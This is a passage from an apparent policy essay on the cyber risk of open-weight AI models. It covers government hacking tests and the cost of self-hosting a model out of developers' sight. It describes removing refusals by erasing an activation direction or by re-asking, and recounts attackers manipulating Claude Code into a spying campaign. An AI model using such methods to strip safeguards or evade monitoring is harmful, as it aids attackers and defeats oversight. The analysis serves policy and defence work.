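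The choice of comparison matters even more in an older study of open-source software. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source code would cost $4.15 billion if it were done once, and $8.8 trillion if every company that uses the code had to write its own version. Few companies would respond to a ban on Chinese models by training their own. They would buy a closed model or download an open one from another country, and neither approach measures their loss, which would be the difference between the replacement and the model they use now.

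### Uses that need the weights themselves

Some work can't be done through a closed model's API at any price. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, need to read and change the numbers inside a model while it runs. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues did this with 13 open chat models and found that refusal depended on a single direction in each model's internal activity. Erasing that direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The experiment helped explain how safeguards work and showed how to remove them.

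Closed developers do such research on their own models, but outsiders cannot repeat it, so open weights matter a great deal to independent safety research. The newest Chinese weights matter less, because Arditi's team worked with fairly small models, some of them American. But researchers need strong open models to learn whether such findings hold near the frontier.

Privacy is a weaker reason to use open weights than it first appears, because closed providers commonly offer security certifications and contracts under which they keep no customer data. Mozilla lists both among the advantages of closed providers. A company needs the weights if it cannot let any provider see its data, or if it has to run the model without an internet connection. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases with a model that runs on a phone with no signal. Brookings adds vehicles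 and rescue drones, which cannot wait for an answer from a distant server.

Adapting a model to a task can be valuable, but few companies do it. In Menlo's survey, 10% of AI developers trained models further, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those developers relied on outside partners. Most customers of open models therefore use them much as they would closed models. The few who adapt them include Airbnb, Anysphere, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

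Finally, nobody can withdraw a downloaded model. A bank that has tested one can keep using that version for years, whereas developers of closed models retire old versions.

### American and European alternatives

None of these uses requires a Chinese model, so the case for keeping access to Chinese models depends on how good the alternatives are. At the start of 2026 the alternatives were poor. The technology chief of Sourcegraph, an American maker of coding tools, told a16z's *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026) that every competitive open coding model the company had tested traced back to a Chinese laboratory. In November the House committees still concluded that the United States lacked a competitive open alternative. The highest American model in the ranking they used came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

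That assessment went out of date within two weeks. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and two days later *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared it with its rivals. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index designed for comparisons over time. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323, which a closed model had reached 177 days earlier, putting it about three months behind Kimi. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than both, at 368.

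Ergo followed several other Western releases. In October the New York company Reflection released Beam. In Reflection's own tests, it performs about as well as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Reflection concedes that Beam is weaker than Kimi K3 but says it needs a third to a quarter as many tokens as some rivals for similar reasoning tasks (虎嗅网, 2026, *Reflection AI发布开放权重模型Beam，主攻编程与推理任务*). If independent tests confirm this, Beam could cost less per job than a model with a lower price per token. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab also offer open models.

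American businesses spend little on European open models. In Menlo's survey, Chinese models and Meta's Llama together took 96% of open-model spending, leaving about 4% for all others, including those from the French company Mistral. A Swiss public consortium has released a model with its training data and code. None of the 16 prominent open models Mozilla examined comes with that much information, so the Swiss model may suit users who care more about knowing how a model was made than about its scores.

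How much a company would lose by switching depends on what it does with the model. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately but would need up to six months to replace one embedded in a larger system. Coinbase made GLM-5.2 a default for routine engineering, and if Reflection's tests are right, Beam could do that work about as well. Switching would be harder for Anysphere, which would have to repeat its own training on a new base model. Several organisations told Understanding AI that they already avoid Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons, so they would lose nothing.

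For most routine work, an American company could probably replace its Chinese model by the end of 2026 with some testing and engineering. Competition from Chinese developers would be harder to replace. Many of the American models are only months old, and Reflection built Beam partly to win customers from those developers. If a ban removed them from the market, the remaining companies would have less reason to keep prices low or keep releasing their best weights.

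## Which open-weight models count as ordinary

Amodei praises only open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, so applying his argument requires a way to tell which models those are. In government tests, the best open models trail the best closed ones at hacking by roughly four to seven months. Because of that lag, open models in July 2026 were still well short of the abilities that had alarmed Anthropic in the spring, but by November they were close. There is hardly any public evidence for biology.

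### Dangerous capability and marginal risk

A capability counts as dangerous only if it materially helps someone cause large-scale harm. This excludes everyday fraud and help that a search engine would give equally well. The definition applies to each model on its own, so a model is no less dangerous when another model has the same ability.

Marginal risk is about a release, and it can be written as a difference:

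marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

Both terms include everything attackers can already use, such as hacking software, earlier open models, and closed models to the extent that attackers can get past their safeguards.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how a capable model can add little marginal risk. Moonshot tested whether models could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). For anyone who already had V4.1-Flash, K3.1 Pro could add at most the 14.3% of tasks that V4.1-Flash failed. If the best open model had instead been the original K3, which solved 33.3%, the same K3.1 Pro would have added at least 47 percentage points,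 and releasing it would have carried much more marginal risk.

The example covers one kind of attack, on a test that Moonshot designed and ran. It also shows a weakness of judging releases by marginal risk alone. If every developer compares its model with the last one released, each increase in risk can look small while the total increase becomes large. Amodei's qualifier refers to dangerous capability, so a rival's earlier release would not make K3.1 Pro ordinary, though it would reduce the harm that withholding K3.1 Pro could prevent.

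### Tests of hacking ability in July 2026

UK AISI first published an estimate of the capability gap in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The capability gap is how many months the best open-weight model is behind the best closed one on a given measure. The institute estimates it by finding a closed model that performed about as well as the open one and counting the months between their release dates.

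The institute first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as cryptography, attacking a website, or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The tasks have four levels of difficulty: 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years in the field, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

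The second test used a cyber range, a simulated network that a model attacks without human help. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and the full attack takes 32 steps. A model has to get in through a website, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and extract data. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. TechInformed points out that the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 16 has therefore done less than half the work.

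Over ten runs on this network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the strongest models at hacking even at release. The four-to-seven-month estimate therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models. In UK AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

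UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks, because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has lost track of what it was doing in a long task. The testers made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller than the one they measured.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same 32-step network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. The first model to complete it was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*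 (2026).

The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Real networks can be harder to attack than "The Last Ones", which has no defenders, does not penalize a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route that the designers planted for the attacker to find.

K3 was much further behind at writing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives models credit for milestones on the way to a full exploit. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run code of their choice on the target. The leading models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and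 K3 for none. K3 earned its score from lesser milestones, such as crashing the engine, which may save a skilled attacker time but do not give an unskilled one control of a machine.

The institutes called these results preliminary. They ran only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted at the time, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn

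K3 was weak at exploits, but three months later Moonshot had developed much of the missing skill. The Decoder had suggested that distillation might explain the weakness. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would collect few examples of attacks. This explanation assumes that Moonshot distilled Claude, as American officials allege. Even if it did, it gained the later skill some other way.

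Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got better at exploits as that training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks, and removed both before the release. A version trained with this material solved 90.5% of Moonshot's exploit tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Removing the material lowered the success rate by only about a tenth, and K3.1 Pro still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

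Moonshot's tasks also required arbitrary code execution. K3 achieved it on a third of them but on none of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench, so Moonshot's test, which gives each model a hint and three attempts, is evidently easier. K3.1 Pro's score of 81% on that test does not show that it could match the models that fully exploited half the flaws in ExploitBench.

Independent results came on 8 December in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). UK AISI compared K3.1 Pro, whose weights had come out in November, with an Anthropic model from June on three new networks, all better secured than "The Last Ones". Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results of the individual runs:

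| Network | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | A small company network with antivirus on every machine; the model starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 runs; average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10 runs; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Patched machines and restricted accounts; the model starts outside and must get in through a vulnerable website | Completed 1 of 10 runs | Completed none; best run reached step 21 of 23 |
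| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no planted route | Completed none of 12 runs | Completed none of 12 runs |

The defences in Doing Life follow baseline security guidance, and both models sometimes worked around the antivirus software. But the samples are too small to rank them. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Twelve failures in a row on Zero Energy would not be surprising for a model that succeeds one time in ten.

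As in July, the networks had no active defenders and no penalty for raising alarms. None included cloud services, which many companies rely on. UK AISI did not test exploit development in December, so nobody has independently checked whether K3.1 Pro has closed the widest gap found in K3.

K3.1 Pro arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5, which is within UK AISI's July estimate. The best closed models had improved in the meantime. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run they completed.

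### Why the testers switched off the safeguards

In the tests of K3 and K3.1 Pro, the institutes disabled the closed models' safeguards but used the Kimi models as Moonshot offered them. With its safeguards on, a closed model will refuse many of these tasks, or a filter will block its answers, so its score reflects the safeguards more than the model's skill. Disabling the safeguards makes sense for estimating the capability gap, because the estimate is meant to predict when open models will acquire abilities that closed ones already have.

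The comparison is misleading for an attacker choosing a tool. K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of UK AISI's tasks, and the testers did not have to modify or trick it. The public version of a closed model has its safeguards on, and according to The Decoder, the abilities revealed by switching them off are nearly impossible to reach through public interfaces. If the two models are equally skilled in the laboratory, the open one is more useful to anyone who cannot get around the closed one's safeguards.

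The July results were therefore less reassuring than they looked. K3 did much worse than the leading models did with their safeguards off, but nobody measured how it compared with what an ordinary criminal could get those models to do. The same problem affects estimates of marginal risk, because a closed model reduces the marginal risk of an open release only if attackers can use the closed model for attacks.

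Open models have safeguards too, but they are weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's narrow tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

### Other estimates of the gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also estimates the gap between open and closed models, using an index of cybersecurity ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model in October, GLM-5.3, scored about the same as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 had 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, had 165, and the two leading closed models in October had 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests. The estimate came out before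 K3.1 Pro's weights were available, so it does not conflict with UK AISI's later finding of a shorter gap.

The gap in general ability is smaller. K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model first reached the same overall score, according to Raschka. For K3, the gap was 95 days.

| Measure | Open model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow hacking tasks (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
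| 32-step network (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| Cybersecurity index (Mantell and Stewart) | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Three new networks (Faisal) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4½ months |
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |

Models from 2025 showed the same pattern. In a comparison by CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on a broad test of knowledge, close to GPT-5's 89.8%. But on a test of exploiting known software flaws, it scored 50.5% to GPT-5's 65.6%. A company that reads only general benchmarks will therefore tend to overestimate how well an open model can hack.

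All these figures compare only public models. Laboratories may have reached the same levels earlier with private models, so the gap between open-weight models and the best model in existence is probably longer.

### Biology

None of these evaluations measured whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. UK AISI warned that its July hacking results can't be used to judge other abilities, and neither institute published biology results with its tests of K3 or K3.1 Pro. There are therefore no biology measurements comparable to the hacking ones for the best open models of late 2026.

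One informal comparison shows that the models are useful to working biologists. For *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models how a laboratory method removes human cells from patient samples, and Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, graded the reports. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each scored 85% on their best attempts, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds.

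The exercise used one harmless question and a single grader, so it cannot show whether K3 would materially help someone trying to spread a disease. Testing that would require comparing people who attempt relevant tasks with and without the model. The exercise does show why a refusal is poor evidence of danger, since a safeguard can block a legitimate question.

Pandemics are Amodei's most serious fear, and also the risk on which the public has the least basis for calling an open model ordinary. A missing test result is not evidence that a model is either dangerous or safe.

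### Whether "ordinary" can be a lasting category

If open models trail closed ones by a constant number of months, they gain dangerous abilities after the same delay as harmless ones. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous in April 2026 that it launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. With a gap of four to seven months, open models would reach a similar level between August and November. K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and the model performed about as well on UK AISI's networks as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

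Open-weight models will probably continue to trail closed ones by about the same amount of time. Faisal reports that UK AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027. Those abilities include breaking into a well-secured network where testers have not deliberately left a way in, which K3.1 Pro failed to do in twelve attempts. The forecast could be wrong if Chinese developers run short of chips or if governments restrict releases. UK AISI said in July that it was uncertain whether the gap would change.

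If the line between ordinary and dangerous stays fixed, the best open models will cross it, and later ones will stay above it. "Ordinary" would then describe older and smaller models, and even those could become dangerous with further training. K3 and K3.1 Pro share the same base, and further training raised the score on Moonshot's exploit test from 33.3% for K3 to 81% for K3.1 Pro. K3's low score therefore applies only to the model as Moonshot released it, and others with enough computing power could try to improve the model in the same way.

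The line could also move as defences improve. A model that finds flaws in old software does less harm once companies have fixed those flaws, so an ability that was dangerous in April might be manageable two years later. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, took an optimistic view early in the autumn, arguing that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview with little public evidence of serious harm. Even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, he wrote, the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

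His first premise is a little too strong, because Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. The absence of visible harm after a few weeks is also weak evidence, since attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not know how an intruder got in. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after a wave of critical software flaws became known in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for a costly period of industry-wide repairs.

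Sceptics make a similar point about GPT-5.5, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of tests and launched without a catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so its launch shows that the public can have such a model with safeguards and gives little evidence about what happens when anyone can download one.

### Who would decide

So far, the developer decides whether a model counts as ordinary. Moonshot says it does not want open weights to advance the absolute frontier of cyber ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that capability should spread gradually and that open access helps defenders. Few developers have stated such a rule, and Moonshot published the figures with and without the security data.

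But the rule sets no upper limit on capability. Once closed models that can break into well-secured networks have been public for three months, the rule would allow Moonshot to release an open model with nearly the same ability. It also treats a closed model with safeguards as equivalent to an open one without them. Moonshot made the comparison on an internal test that outsiders cannot check.

The government institutes UK AISI and CAISI are more independent, but neither can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. They published their results on K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights, but UK AISI published its results on K3.1 Pro nearly five weeks after those weights were public. Both institutes report measurements without certifying any model as ordinary.

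Beijing does have that power, and in October it drafted a permit system for releases. But a Chinese regulator would judge the danger to China and might accept risks that Americans would not. Under Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing, the decision would at least come before the release, although governments would still have to agree on a threshold.

### The best open models of late 2026

In July, K3 could reasonably be called ordinary, at least at hacking. It rarely completed an attack on a weakly defended network and could not fully exploit any flaw in ExploitBench. The models that followed it are harder to call ordinary.

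K3.1 Pro could still be called ordinary because it failed against a well-secured network and has never faced active defenders in UK AISI's tests. Breaking into one small company is a serious crime but not large-scale harm. But a criminal group could use copies of the model to attack many small companies at once, with less skill than such attacks once required. If even a modest share succeeded, the total harm could be large.

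Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 also built working exploits for real software in a controlled test by Epoch AI. It exploited six versions of the Firefox browser by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Lambert cautions that an exploit is only one part of an attack, because a criminal must still set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. But Firefox has more than 200 million users, so a successful attack could still cause large-scale harm.

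On this evidence, the best open models are at or past the line for cyber capability. This conclusion is stronger if Anthropic's judgement of Mythos Preview in April was right, and weaker if the company exaggerated, as some critics think. The many older and smaller models that can summarise a support call or review routine code still fit Amodei's description of a public good, as far as the published tests can show. K3.1 Pro probably does not, even though most of the American companies that use it will never ask it to carry out a cyberattack.

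## What someone with enough compute can do with downloaded weights

Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can use all of its abilities without the developer's knowledge. For the largest open models, running one private copy costs about $72 an hour, and a large misuse campaign would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. The cost of compute therefore limits the scale of misuse more than it limits who can attempt it.

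### Safeguards, monitoring and recall

Refusal training is the only one of a closed model's usual safeguards that comes with the weights, and AISI describes it as often easy to reverse. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the research group EleutherAI, adds that further training can undo such protections even by accident. A company that adapts a model to its own documents might weaken the refusals without meaning to.

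Losing safeguards currently matters less for hacking than it might, because the best open models have few to lose. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and network attacks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called that model's safeguards and security "mixed". Stronger refusals would help against casual misuse, but a determined attacker with the weights could probably remove those too.

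The loss of monitoring is more serious. A request to find the flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief, so a model that evaluates each request separately will often help both. The developer of a closed model can also track an account over several weeks and notice that it is probing the networks of thirty unrelated organisations. With an open model, only whoever runs the server can do this, so a commercial host could monitor its customers, but no one monitors an attacker who self-hosts.

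The developer also can no longer correct a mistake. It can publish a safer version of the model, but attackers can keep the old one.

The best time for caution is therefore before release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but at first gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It held back the weights for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Z.ai released the weights about two months later. Such a delay gives defenders time to prepare, but a developer can't withhold a model's weights again once they are public.

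### The hardware for one copy

How much compute an attacker needs depends on whether they want to run a model once, run many copies for months, or train it further. To run it at all, they need enough accelerator memory to hold the weights. One byte is 8 bits, so for a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of K3:

- at 8 bits per parameter, 2.8 trillion × 1 byte = 2,800 gigabytes (GB);
- at 4 bits per parameter, 2.8 trillion × ½ byte = 1,400 GB.

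Nvidia's B300, a current accelerator, has 288 GB of memory, and the older H100 has 80 GB. Dividing the size of the weights by the memory of one accelerator gives the smallest number that could hold them:

| Weights | Size | B300s | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per parameter | 2,800 GB | 10 | 35 |
| 4 bits per parameter | 1,400 GB | 5 | 18 |
| K3's actual files | 1,561 GB | 6 | 20 |

Moonshot published K3 at 4 bits, but its files exceed 1,400 GB because some parts use 16 bits. The accelerators also need spare memory for the text the model is working on, and companies usually rent them in servers of eight. The practical minimum is therefore one server with eight B300s, which have 2,304 GB of memory in total. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by vLLM, a widely used program for running models, says K3 can "barely fit" on such a server. A server with eight B200s, the previous version of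 the chip, falls 25 GB short, so an operator would need two of those servers.

The cloud company Runpod rents a server with eight B300s for $71.92 an hour. By following its published instructions, a customer can go from an empty account to a working copy of K3 in about an hour, most of it spent moving the files. Other companies charge similar prices. Akash Network cites an index of 69 providers in which the median price of a B300 in August 2026 was $7.98 an hour, or about $64 for eight. Hyperstack, another cloud company, ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, although the official instructions for K3 do not list that chip.

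These prices also apply to K3.1 Pro, because it is K3 with more training. Moonshot's advice to use 64 or more accelerators is meant for companies that serve many users at once. Runpod's single-server set-up handles about 128,000 tokens at a time instead of the full million, so during a long attack the model would have to work from summaries of its earlier steps.

### The cost of running many copies

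AISI estimated that running a model on one of its simulated networks for 100 million tokens costs about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, compared with $46 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ. DeepSeek has since raised its prices.

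DeepSeek's model got less far than the others, so a cheap run with it is not necessarily a cheap attack. AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, about a forty-fifth as much. This comparison leaves out the hardest tasks, where a weaker model might need many attempts or never succeed.

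A hundred million tokens can cost so little because a model working on a long task processes its earlier work again at every step, and hosts charge less for text they have already processed. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot's launch prices for K3 were $3.00 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 for repeated input and $15.00 for output. At those prices, 100 million tokens would cost $30 if they were all repeated input and $1,500 if they were all output.

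Faisal reports that the newer K3.1 Pro's successful runs on AISI's networks cost about $42 each. The model succeeded in three out of ten runs on the easiest of the three networks. If failed runs cost the same, each success there cost about $140 in computing.

AISI bought that computing through an API, where a host can see what the model is doing. Using a private server hides the activity but costs more unless the attacker keeps the server busy. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* measured a B300 processing 6,083 tokens a second while giving each user a reasonable speed. At that rate, a run of 100 million tokens takes 4.6 accelerator-hours. It costs about $36 at the median price of $7.98 per accelerator-hour, or $10 to $14 at the $2.26 to $3.00 that SemiAnalysis assumes.

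Few attackers could use a server that efficiently. Someone who ran one attack at a time would waste most of its capacity and pay about $1,700 for an attack that lasted a day. Privacy therefore costs an occasional attacker a lot, but someone who attacks many targets at once gets it almost for free. A group with 64 B300s could do up to 10,000 runs in a month for about $370,000 if the machines were never idle.

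### Training a model further

Further training can be cheap or very expensive, depending on its purpose. Lighter methods train a small set of extra parameters and leave the original ones unchanged, which takes little more memory than running the model. This can change how a model behaves or adapt it to a narrow subject. Runpod lists such training among the uses of the server it rents out, which would cost about $12,000 for a week.

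Training all of the parameters takes far more hardware, because the accelerators must also store how each parameter is changing. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, so 2.8 trillion parameters would need 44,800 GB, or at least 156 B300s. Twenty servers, with 160 B300s in total, would cost about $920,000 a month at the median price. Cheaper methods exist, but they require more expertise.

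Large gains in ability are possible without building a new model. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by training GLM-5.2 further, and Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro from K3 in the same way. But both companies already had the engineers and the training systems. Moonshot says it trained K3.1 Pro on tasks from hundreds of fields and reworked its software for running and checking them. It did not disclose how much compute this took. A criminal group that rented the same accelerators would still need thousands of good training tasks, a reliable way to grade the results, and people who knew how to use both.

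### Which attackers can afford it

The estimates below use Runpod's price for a single server and the median price for larger numbers of B300s. They exclude staff costs and any discount for a long contract.

| Use of a model the size of K3 | Approximate cost | Who could probably manage it |
|---|---|---|
| One private copy for a day | $1,700 | An individual with technical skill |
| Light further training for a week | $12,000 | A small team |
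| One private copy for a month | $52,000 | A well-funded small team or a criminal group |
| 64 accelerators for a month | $370,000 | A rich criminal group or a state |
| Training all parameters for a month | $920,000 | A state, or possibly a very rich criminal group |

States can meet all of these needs, and many can do so on hardware they already own. They also need open weights least, since a capable state may have its own models or hackers. Open weights probably add most to the abilities of criminal groups and small teams, which could not train such a model themselves but can afford to run one. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, for example, describes how the security firm Irregular ran its own copy of K3 to test the model's hacking skills. A criminal group with skills similar to Irregular's could also run its own copy.

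The cost of computing matters much less for biological weapons. A criminal attacking thousands of companies needs many copies of a model running for a long time, but someone who wants help with a dangerous virus may need only one copy for a few days, and would spend more on laboratory work than on computing. If an open model could give that help, the price of accelerators would exclude very few people.

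### Cloud providers as a point of control

Anyone who wants to run K3 has to own, rent or break into a server room. This gives governments and cloud companies a chance to stop misuse that they would not have if K3 ran on a laptop. A cloud provider knows who pays the bill, can ask large customers what they are doing, and can cut off a server that is attacking other machines. These checks would be most useful against large campaigns, because few customers rent 64 accelerators anonymously.

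They would do less against someone who rents a single server for a day. That order looks like thousands of legitimate ones, and the provider normally does not read the output of its customers' models. A refused customer can also try another of the 69 providers in the index, or one in a country with looser rules. Criminals can use stolen cloud accounts, so that the bill and the suspicion fall on someone else. Controls on only the newest chips would miss older chips, and Hyperstack showed that enough of those can run K3.

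Attackers can also choose a model that needs less hardware. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. At 4 bits each, they take up 372 GB and fit on two B300s, which rent for about $16 an hour. Outside developers have compressed K3 itself to 594 GB, small enough for eight H100s at about $27 an hour, although heavy compression usually makes a model less capable.

The cost of a given ability has fallen mainly because newer models do more with the same hardware. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out five months after Opus 4.5 and reliably solved the same tasks for a small fraction of the price. Hardware itself is not getting steadily cheaper, and Akash Network, which sells computing, expects rental prices for newer accelerators to rise by 10% to 20% in 2027. If models keep improving this way, an attack that needs a server room today will need much less hardware later, and checks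 on large customers will catch fewer attackers.

### Documented misuse of closed and open models

Defenders of open weights reply that criminals and spies misuse closed models too, and the best-documented case supports them. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding assistant, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The attackers manipulated the model into doing 80% to 90% of the work without direct human control, according to CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic*. BISI's *Anthropic AI cyberattacks* lists government agencies, financial institutions, technology firms and chemical manufacturers among the targets. Only a handful of the intrusions reportedly succeeded.

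The attackers got past Claude's refusals, which is good evidence against relying on a closed model's refusals. The case is also good evidence for the value of monitoring, because Anthropic found the campaign by seeing how people were using its model. If the group had run an open model on its own servers, no AI company would have been able to notice.

The evidence that hackers use open-weight models is thinner. Axios reported in August 2026 that researchers at Dream, a cybersecurity company, had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software that directs a model and gives it tools, and an open-source agent can work with a closed model. The attack therefore shows that hackers are using openly available AI software, but not that they used an open-weight model.

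Comparing the number of known cases would be misleading. Developers of closed models look for misuse and sometimes publish what they find, while investigators of an attack with a self-hosted model may never learn that AI was involved. Both attacks also happened before the release of K3.1 Pro, when open models were weaker at hacking.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusals are easy to remove because the withheld information is still in the model's weights. Some researchers therefore try to keep that information out of the weights, so that removing a model's refusals will not reveal, for example, how to make a weapon.

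Researchers from Oxford University, EleutherAI and UK AISI tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), as the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025) recounts. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help with biological weapons. To simulate an attack, they then trained the models on as much as 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier protections added after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

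However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or let the model search for it. Filtering therefore helps most when an attacker doesn't already have the information and would struggle to find it. The models were also about 400 times smaller than K3, and a larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from what it knows. A well-funded attacker could train for longer than the researchers did.

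Filtering also deprives legitimate scientists of the same knowledge. A developer that wanted one model for vaccine researchers and another for the public would have to train two. AE Studio, an American technology company, worked with Anthropic on a method to avoid this. In July, Amodei mentioned it as a promising way to make open weights safer.

### Modules that the developer can delete

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method called GRAM, short for Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules. GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. On ordinary text, training works roughly as usual. When the model trains on virology text, it can use its general knowledge, but most of what it learns goes into the virology module, because the training often freezes the general parameters.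 The developer can later delete the module, which removes most of the model's virology knowledge.

A developer of open models could use this to publish the weights without the sensitive modules and reserve the complete version for approved laboratories. The developer would have to delete the modules before release, because anyone who received the complete weights could keep them.

The researchers first tried the method on two million short children's stories. They chose four of the 48 topics, including aliens, and gave each its own module. After they deleted a topic's module, the model performed almost exactly like one trained without stories on that topic.

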